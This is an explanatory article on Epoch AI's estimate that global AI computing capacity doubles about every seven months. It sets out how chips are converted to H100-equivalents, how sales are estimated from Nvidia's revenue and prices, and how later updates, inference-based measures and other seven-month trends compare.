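# Epoch AI's estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months

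## What Epoch AI found and what it counted

Since 2022 the combined computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the hardware, money and electricity used in AI and on what AI systems can do. Its 90% confidence interval is 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of six to eight months. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest.

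Josh You, Venkat Somala, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson published the estimate on 9 January 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings. Nobody publishes a complete count of AI chips. Nvidia discloses a fair amount about its shipments and most other companies much less, so Epoch AI estimated the figures in the underlying database, *AI Chip Sales*, from financial reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and press coverage. In most of the ranges Epoch gives for its chip counts, the high end is about twice the low end. The seven-month doubling time therefore describes a trend in estimates, some of which are much more reliable than others.

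### AI chips, their designers and their uses

An AI chip is a processor designed to carry out the very large number of simultaneous multiplications and additions that AI models need. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

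Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips and send the designs to TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan that makes nearly all of the world's supply. Huawei, in China, depends on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Epoch sorts capacity by designer, so Nvidia's 60% is a share of the chips sold. It is a poor guide to how much computing power Nvidia itself owns, since Nvidia sells to other companies. Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centres. Even within a single building, the designer, owner and user of the chips are not always the same company. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs its own Trainium chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them.

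Developers use these chips for training and inference. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text or other data over weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task. Much the same hardware can do both, and Epoch's total does not divide it between them, so a larger total could mean bigger models, more users or both.

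### Installed capacity and new capacity

Epoch converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that it can add them up. A chip's value in H100e is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of one H100. New capacity is the number of H100e sold in one quarter, and installed capacity is the running total sold since the data begin.

New capacity and installed capacity can grow at different rates. Suppose a country buys 10 H100e in the first quarter of a year, then 20, 30 and 40 in the next three. Its installed capacity goes from 10 to 30, 60 and 100. In the last quarter, new capacity rises by a third, from 30 to 40, while installed capacity rises by two-thirds, from 60 to 100. If the country buys another 40 in the following quarter, new capacity does not grow, but installed capacity grows by 40%. A claim that "AI computing capacity" doubles every so many months therefore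 means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to new or installed capacity.

Calling this capacity "installed" also slightly overstates it. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready for use, even if nobody has switched them on, and it does not subtract retired chips. It regards the effect of retirements as small, and arithmetic supports this. If the total grows 3.3-fold a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up only about 9% of it, so scrapping them all would change little. A delay between delivery and operation has a larger effect on how much capacity is running. With the same growth and a three-month lag, only about 74% of the capacity sold would be running at any moment, though the growth rate would be unaffected if the lag stayed constant.

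The data start in the first quarter of 2022 for Nvidia, the last quarter of 2022 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI does not fill in the missing earlier data, reasoning that the last three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and probably less before that.

The table on Epoch's page gives a sense of the quantities. Its central estimates add up to about 5.0 million H100e sold by the end of September 2024 and about 16.5 million a year later, a 3.3-fold rise. (These sums are recalculations from the table, not figures that Epoch published.)

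The step from a yearly growth factor to a doubling time is short. A quantity that multiplies by g every year has multiplied by g^(t/12) after t months. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

t = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 3.3, ln g is 1.194 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time t is 6.97 months. The ends of the confidence interval, 2.7 and 4.1, give 8.4 and 5.9 months, which round to Epoch's eight and six. This 2.5-month difference compounds, so four years of growth multiply capacity by 53 at the low end, 119 at the central rate and 283 at the high end.

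Epoch's headline is about total capacity, but the 3.3 figure is the slope of a trend fitted to quarterly sales. Strictly, it is the growth rate of new capacity, and it applies to the installed total only if sales have grown steadily for long enough.

### Publication and later updates

Before its broader January estimate, Epoch AI had estimated the growth of computing power from Nvidia chips alone at about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which corresponds to a doubling every ten months.

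The sales database made the wider count possible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the database's publication date as 8 January 2026, while Epoch AI dates its own announcement 13 January. That announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average power consumption of New York City, before counting the overheads of servers and buildings.

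The seven-month estimate followed on 9 January. By the end of March the Croatian magazine Mreža had reported it in *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, included it in April.

The table on the estimate's page dates from 28 January and still includes about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch cut that number to about 1.4 million on 23 March after finding disclosures from Amazon. The cut would lower the table's total of about 18 million H100e by only about 0.7 million.

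Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 24 November 2026 as the latest update to the sales database. On 2 December, the page still gave growth of 3.3-fold a year and a doubling time of seven months, above the same January table. Epoch appears not to have rerun the calculation, so the unchanged estimate is not evidence that newer data confirm it.

Newer findings from Epoch point to slower growth. An entry of 18 November in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of computing capacity over one year at 2.6-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of 8.7 months. A Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says the comparison covers all chips sold to date and runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. This is compatible with the January estimate, which averages over a period that began in 2022 and included an exceptional surge in 2023.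 But seven months is probably too short a doubling time for late 2026.

Epoch's emphasis has also shifted. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated on 5 November, features a nine-month doubling time for new capacity since 2024 and gives no growth rate for the installed total. Journalists can easily confuse the two quantities. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch for a stock of about 20 million AI chips and expect that number to double every nine months. The dashboard's nine-month figure is for the computing power sold per quarter, and newer chips provide far more computing power than older ones.

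### Other figures of seven months

Two unrelated trends in AI have the same doubling time, and both turn up in the same discussions.

The better-known one comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model is likely to succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, which are largely software work, then runs the AI on the tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days, or about every seven months, between 2019 and 2025. For models since 2023 alone, it doubled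 every 131 days.

METR's trend concerns what models can accomplish and Epoch's concerns the world's hardware, so neither number is evidence for the other. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts METR's older seven-month doubling time into growth of about 3.3-fold a year. This matches Epoch's yearly figure only because the formula above gives the same result for any seven-month doubling.

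The other figure is easier to confuse with the global estimate, because it also comes from Epoch and uses the same unit. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the largest single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also 3.3-fold a year. For this figure, Epoch estimates the capacity of each building complex separately, mostly from satellite images, permits and public statements. The record was about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, at Colossus 1, and about 760,000 by the end of May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus.

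This trend rests on ten data points. When Epoch randomly varied the data a thousand times to simulate errors in size and date, the middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, so the exact agreement with the growth of the worldwide total is partly luck. The total can also grow quickly through many medium-sized sites while the record stays the same. Epoch expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, which was then nearing completion, until the second half of 2027.

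Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a brief on a technology website, also mistakenly applied a warning about a different Epoch dataset to the seven-month doubling. It reported that the estimate covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and concluded that the true total must be much larger than Epoch's numbers show. The warning applies to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a list of over 500 large computing facilities, which covered an estimated 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025. Epoch has since stopped recommending that list in favour of newer data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper based on the list, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

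The seven-month estimate starts from sales rather than from that list. The five designers in the sales database account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI also uses the sales total to judge how complete its lists of facilities are. It compared the 5.2 million H100e operating at the sites in its data-centre record at the end of March 2026 with the 20.2 million sold through 2025, and put the record's coverage at 26%.

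## How different AI chips are put on one scale

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing capacity, because Nvidia's main chips of 2025 can perform eight times as many operations per second as its main chip of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, while their combined computing power doubled. Computing power grew faster than shipments because of a shift to more powerful chips. Epoch corrects for such shifts by measuring capacity in H100-equivalents.

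### From chip counts to H100-equivalents

For each type of chip, the conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

An operation is a single multiplication or addition, and an 8-bit operation uses numbers stored as eight binary digits. Eight digits can represent only 256 different values, but AI models work well with such low precision. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. An H100, for example, peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit ones. Epoch accepts both common 8-bit formats, FP8 (which works like scientific notation) and INT8 (whole numbers).

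"Dense" means the chip carries out every operation. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" rate for these, typically twice the dense one. Most models lack this pattern. Comparing one chip's sparse rate with another's dense rate would typically overstate the first chip's relative speed by a factor of two.

The conversion factors below come from dividing the H100e in Epoch AI's January table by the number of chips.

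| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

For most chips, the speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains, so the main uncertainty in the H100e total is the number of chips. Huawei's factor is less certain than the others because Epoch does not know the average specifications of the chips Huawei ships.

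For example, Epoch's central estimates are that Nvidia sold 520,940 B200s, 328,883 H100s and H200s, and 362,365 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, or about 1.2 million chips. The B200s count as 1,316,170 H100e, the H100s and H200s as 328,883, and the H20s as 54,199, for a total of about 1.7 million H100e. The H20s make up 30% of the chips but 3% of the capacity.

Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a raw total. For example, the 18 million H100e in the January table equal about 36 billion trillion operations per second. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that they are now widely used for inference and training at the major AI companies.

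The choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference to the ratios between chips, since most chips speed up by the same factor when they use shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 is an important exception. It has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but is 50% faster with 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for inference. In its work on chip prices, Epoch AI uses a different unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A B300 counts as about one and a half B200s by that measure, although the two are equal on the H100e scale.

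Measured results fall in between. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of results from the MLPerf industry benchmark, includes a test in which eight B300s generated 1.2 times as much text per second as eight B200s running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. With Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, the B300s were very slightly slower.

### What peak specifications leave out

Epoch regards operations per second as the most useful single measure of an AI chip, but calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. One reason is that a chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its processor, and in inference it often spends more time fetching them from memory than multiplying them.

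Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second, decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it must fetch the model's weights and the cache from memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long prefill and decoding take when Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, runs on a rack of 72 GB200s. (The GB200 and GB300 are the B200 and B300 packaged with one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors.) The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them from memory. One read of the weights can serve many users, but the rack has to read each user's cache separately. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of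 1,000, prefill for 100 users takes about 100 milliseconds and depends on the speed of calculation. Decoding takes about 920 milliseconds and depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read their memory. Doubling the chips' peak operations per second would halve the prefill time but leave the decoding time unchanged.

Operators can overlap the two stages, so that processors start on new prompts while waiting for memory. Epoch calculates that processing speed becomes the limit once a rack serves about 870 users at a time. Whether memory bandwidth or processing speed limits a chip can therefore depend on how it is used.

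Chips also fall short of their peak rates in practice. Epoch fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their peak operations and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for time lost in communication between chips. These corrections cut the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

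Communication between chips matters because large models do not fit on one chip. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an August 2026 article by the investment firm Wing VC, cites a test by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack where fast links connect 72 chips. But in the MLPerf results on Nvidia's page, each chip in a 72-chip GB200 rack running the same model produced about 6,750 tokens per second, slightly less than the roughly 7,320 from each B200 in an eight-chip server. The difference probably depends largely on how quickly each user must receive an answer.

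Better software can also raise the output of chips already in use. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) gives Nvidia's figure of up to five times the performance from the same GB200s after four months of software improvements, for tasks that need fast responses. Wing VC reports a 19-fold gain for AMD's MI355X on one model between February and May 2026. A gain that large reflects the poor quality of the early software more than the capability of the chip. These improvements don't change the H100e total, which depends only on the hardware.

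Memory bandwidth would not make a better universal unit. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Groq's inference chips have no high-bandwidth memory. They keep their data in memory built into the processor, so they would add nothing to a total of high-bandwidth memory, even though they can move 150 terabytes per second.

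*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, argues that different uses of agents need substantially different balances of calculation, memory bandwidth and memory size. Chip designers have begun to build for particular kinds of work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 20% fewer peak 4-bit operations than its large-scale training chip, the TPU 8t, but about a third more memory and memory bandwidth. A scale based on peak operations ranks the training chip higher, even for buyers who only want to run models.

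### The H20

The H100e scale is most misleading for Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the United States tightened export controls in October 2023. The rules limited processing power but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia cut the chip's calculation speed and kept its memory fast. The standard H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

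An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. It would take almost seven times as long as an H100 to process a prompt if calculation speed were the only constraint, but it would write the answer about 1.2 times as fast if memory bandwidth were the only constraint. Real inference lies between these extremes, so the H20 is weak for training but fairly good for running models.

Epoch's table lists about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to about 224,000 H100e, just over 1% of the total. Their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the H100e figure. In the first quarter of 2025, H20s made up 3% of the capacity Nvidia sold but about a fifth of the memory bandwidth. The choice of unit has little effect on the worldwide growth rate because the H20 is a small part of the total, but it matters much more for estimates of computing power in China, where the H20s went.

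### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch has since developed a separate measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on 9 November 2026. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. According to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, based on processing speed, the size and bandwidth of the memory, the speed of the links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers.

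For its estimate, Epoch assumes a workload in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. This resembles an agent that has been working on a software project for a long time and has just received the result of its latest step. Such a request has little new text to process but a very large cache to store and read. In Epoch's earlier example, the cache for 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6 took up 280 megabytes. At the same rate, 262,000 tokens need about 9 gigabytes, so the entire memory of an H100 could hold fewer than nine such caches, even without the model itself.

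On this index one GB300 counts as eight H200s, whereas on the H100e scale it counts as only 2.5. Memory specifications alone cannot explain the difference, since a GB300 has about twice the memory of an H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Its 4-bit speed also contributes, as do its links, which let more chips share one copy of a model and so leave more memory on each chip for caches. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model leaves 78 gigabytes per chip. If 72 GB300s share one copy of the same model, about 280 gigabytes per chip remain, or 3.6 times as much.

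The assumed workload is at the demanding end of what agents do. In the 230 longer coding and office sessions of a new MLPerf test, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, which few sessions reach (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA also reports that requests average about 27,000 tokens and reach at most 131,000 in a test of coding agents by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. With shorter contexts, caches take up less memory, and the advantage of newer chips may be smaller.

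Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, and found that a GB300's measured throughput was about half what the index predicted. Some shortfall is unsurprising because the index leaves out software maturity and the efficiency of particular models. If every chip fell short by half, comparisons between them would still hold. But if an H200 came close to its predicted throughput, a GB300 would be worth about four H200s rather than the eight the index implies.

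Nvidia's own comparisons show far larger gaps. The company reports that GB300s can serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s. A GB300 has about twice the rated power of an H200, so each chip could serve up to roughly 40 times as many. The 20-fold figure is Nvidia's best case, for one model under one set of speed requirements.

The comparison between the GB300 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, varies just as much, so no single conversion factor can describe it under all conditions. In Epoch's index, a Vera Rubin chip counts as about 2.2 GB300s. In Nvidia's provisional MLPerf results for Kimi K3, 32 Vera Rubin chips produced about 41,400 tokens per second and 48 GB300s about 2,200, a 28-fold difference per chip. Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second on average. That requirement probably explains much of the gap, because the GB300s met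 it while serving only 48 requests at a time, compared with 1,024 for the Vera Rubin chips.

### How much the growth rate depends on the unit

On 18 November, Li applied the index to Epoch's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Installed capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, while capacity measured in peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Growth of 4.6-fold a year means a doubling about every 5.5 months. The interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped, but not the choice of workload, which could matter more.

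A change of unit affects the growth rate only if it affects old and new chips differently. If every chip reached only 40% of its peak speed, useful capacity would be 40% of the official total every year and would grow at the same rate. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so by Epoch's index the average H100e was 77% more useful for agentic work in mid-2026 than a year earlier, because Blackwell chips, which score much higher on the index, had become a larger part of the total.

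Using other units based on operations makes little difference to the January estimate. Counting each B300 for 50% more, to reflect its 4-bit speed, raises the table's growth in the year to September 2025 from 3.3-fold to 3.5-fold and shortens the doubling time from 7.0 to 6.6 months. Measuring memory bandwidth instead makes a larger difference. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months, while total processing speed was growing 3.4-fold a year.

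Yet the same May analysis found that the world's capacity for inference was growing only 3.4-fold a year, no faster than processing speed, even for prompts of 128,000 tokens. Much of the difference from the November result probably comes from how each analysis treats the cache. In May, Epoch assumed that chips process each prompt from the beginning, which takes a lot of calculation. The index assumes that nearly all of the context is already in the cache, so performance depends more on memory. Agents reuse most of their context, so the later assumption is closer to how they work, although most of them need fewer than 262,000 tokens.

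The gap between the two growth rates may not last. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large on Epoch's index, and Epoch expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Vera Rubin's peak rate of 4-bit operations is about 3.3 times that of a GB300, but its score on the index is only 2.2 times as high. If its 8-bit speed rises about as much as its 4-bit speed, the gap will reverse, and H100e will overstate the growth in capacity for long agentic tasks after a year of understating it.

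## Counting Nvidia and AMD chips from revenue and prices

To calculate a total in H100e, Epoch needs to know how many chips of each type companies have sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it works back from quarterly revenue and reported prices, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. For each model in each quarter:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ the model's average price

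If a company earns $10 billion from AI chips in a quarter, and 60% of that comes from a model that costs $30,000, the company has sold 200,000 chips of that model. An error in the revenue or the share changes the count by the same percentage, but a price that is 10% too high makes the count 9% too low.

Epoch does not know these inputs exactly, so it gives each a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the formula's result, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% confidence interval. The interval is only as reliable as the input ranges. Epoch sets many of those by judgement, and it calls its price range for one Nvidia chip "somewhat unprincipled".

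Epoch AI models prices with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. A price 25% above the central value is therefore as likely as one 20% below it. The central value is the geometric mean of the two ends of the price range (the square root of their product).

### Nvidia's data-centre revenue

Nvidia sells all of its mainstream AI chips through its data-centre division, which has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. Nvidia splits the division's revenue into compute and networking. Epoch leaves out the networking revenue because it comes from the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips to each other.

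| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | $162.4 billion |

The first three rows are Epoch's figures, and the last comes from Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Nvidia did not publish a split for fiscal 2023, so Epoch assumed that compute made up 75%. For fiscal 2025, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* gives $102.2 billion of compute revenue, negligibly less than Epoch's figure.

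Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, as Our World in Data explains, so fiscal 2025 covers nearly all of calendar 2024. Epoch's January table includes revenue only up to 26 October 2025. Nvidia made another $51 billion in compute revenue over the next three months, more than in all of fiscal 2024.

Nvidia's compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue. Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware is therefore the input known most precisely in the formula.

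### Dividing the revenue between chips

Nvidia does not consistently report sales by model, but its executives give many details about them when presenting quarterly results. The company reported that by January 2023 the H100 was already bringing in much more revenue than the older A100. It said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11.0 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. By the quarter to October 2025, the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, describing H20 sales in that quarter as insignificant.

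Epoch estimates revenue from the chips Nvidia made for China mainly from the country's share of Nvidia's sales. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there, so Epoch attributes about 20% of that revenue to those two chips through late 2023. It attributes about 13% to the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025.

Epoch counts the H200 together with the H100, and the less powerful B100 together with the B200, because Nvidia does not separate them. It also sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, to zero, so the model counts any L40 revenue as extra H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, which at Epoch's H100 prices would add up to about 100,000 H100s.

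### What the chips cost

Epoch uses these price ranges for Nvidia's main chips:

| Chip | Period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100, H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100, H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100, H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Published estimates of the H100's price differ widely. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts generally put it between $25,000 and $40,000. SemiAnalysis estimated an average of $24,000 for that year, and in September it told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000–23,000 after a price cut. The H200 probably pushed the average up. It has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, and this extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000 and would add about $4,000 to the price at the company's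 usual profit margin.

Data centres usually install AI chips in servers, and Nvidia's revenue per chip also depends on who assembles them. One estimate puts the price of a server with eight H100s about 38% above that of the chips alone. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue includes the other parts, so its revenue per chip is higher than the chip's price. When a company such as Dell or Supermicro assembles the server, Nvidia earns revenue only from the parts it supplies.

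One article from 2023 estimated that servers assembled by Nvidia brought in 20% of its data-centre revenue. If those servers sold at a 38% premium over the AI chips alone, their other parts would account for about 5.5% of data-centre revenue. Epoch does not model server sales separately but widens its price ranges to allow for them, and it raised the H100 range for 2024 and 2025 partly for this reason. The prices in the table are best understood as Nvidia's compute revenue per chip.

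Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72, and part of a rack's price counts as networking revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of GB200s costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter, and Epoch treats that as a rough upper limit for networking's share of a rack's price. Taking 18% off the SemiAnalysis figures leaves about $36,000–40,000 per chip. Epoch considers a range of $35,000–40,000 reasonable but narrow, and widens it to $33,000–42,000.

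Other evidence suggests somewhat lower prices for a B200 on its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that one would cost $30,000–40,000. Epoch also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 if Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the price as gross profit. For the GB300, Epoch adds 10–20% to the GB200 price, mainly because the chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

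### One quarter worked through

The last quarter of 2024, when Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in volume, illustrates the steps. Most of it falls within Nvidia's fiscal quarter from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, for which Nvidia reports $32.6 billion of compute revenue. If 97% of this came from hardware, the middle of Epoch's range, Nvidia's hardware revenue was $31.6 billion.

Blackwell's $11.0 billion was 34% of compute revenue, and Epoch uses a share of about 33%. The H20 gets 13%, which leaves 54% for the H100 and H200. Dividing each model's revenue by the centre of its price range gives the number of chips:

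| Model | Share | Revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 33% | $10.4 billion | $37,200 | 280,000 |
| H100, H200 | 54% | $17.1 billion | $28,200 | 605,000 |
| H20 | 13% | $4.1 billion | $12,200 | 336,000 |

Epoch AI then assigns these chips to calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This fiscal quarter had 91 days, 65 of them in 2024, so 65/91 of the B200s, or about 200,000, belong to the last quarter of 2024. For the other models, Epoch adds 27 days of sales from the previous fiscal quarter, when compute revenue was $27.6 billion and it counts no Blackwell chips. The totals are about 677,000 H100s and H200s and 325,000 H20s.

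The January table lists 201,198 B200s, 681,252 H100s and H200s, and 325,386 H20s for the quarter. The hand calculation comes within 1% of all three, so Epoch's central estimates for Nvidia depend on little more than the formula, a few published revenue figures and the price ranges.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of B200s is about 172,000 to 235,000. Most of this uncertainty comes from the price, since varying only the price, from $33,000 to $42,000, would give counts from 226,000 down to 177,000.

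Assuming a constant rate of sales is least accurate when a new chip is being introduced. If B200 sales had risen in a straight line from zero over the 91-day fiscal quarter, only about 143,000 of the 280,000 chips would have sold by the end of December, and the rest would fall in the first quarter of 2025. This changes when the capacity is added, but not the total installed by the end of the fiscal quarter.

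How Epoch divides revenue among chip models affects its capacity estimate more than its chip count. At these prices, $1 billion buys about 35,500 H100s or 26,900 B200s, but the B200s count as 68,000 H100e. If Epoch wrongly assigned $1 billion of B200 revenue to the H100, it would count 8,600 chips too many and miss about 32,000 H100e of capacity.

### Nvidia's shipment disclosure

In late October 2025, Huang gave figures that allow a direct test of the model. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs over the previous four quarters, and puts shipments of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at 4 million. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Hopper had brought in $100 billion. The shipment figures exclude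 China, so they leave out the H20 and H800.

Huang's 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips, because he counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside each chip. Nvidia joins two dies in one package to make each B200 or B300. Customers buy the package as a single GPU, and the rating of 2.5 H100e applies to the whole package. As Epoch AI points out, Nvidia noted in small print on the accompanying slide that Blackwell has two GPUs per chip.

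Nvidia's revenue supports this reading. The company earned about $144 billion from compute over those four quarters. If it had sold 6 million complete Blackwell chips, it would have earned less than $24,000 from each, even if it had sold nothing else. That is well below what analysts and Huang said the chips cost. Counting 6 million complete chips would overstate computing capacity by about 7.6 million H100e.

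Epoch compared its model with the corrected figures:

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper, because Huang might well have called 4.3 million chips 4 million. It cannot easily explain the Blackwell difference, because Epoch's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would presumably have rounded to 5 million.

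Epoch's confidence intervals do not cover the difference either. Adding up the high ends for every Blackwell model and quarter, as if all the errors went in the same direction, gives 2.97 million chips, still slightly below Nvidia's figure. Unless Huang's number was very rough, Epoch's ranges for Blackwell are too narrow or at least one of the assumptions behind them is wrong.

Epoch suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, because it uses prices for the GB200 and GB300, and B200s and B300s sold outside those systems cost less. At Epoch's central prices, the chips in the model are worth about $100 billion, an average of $39,400 each. If the same amount bought 3 million chips, the average would be $33,300, which is close to the bottom of the GB200 range and below the GB300 range.

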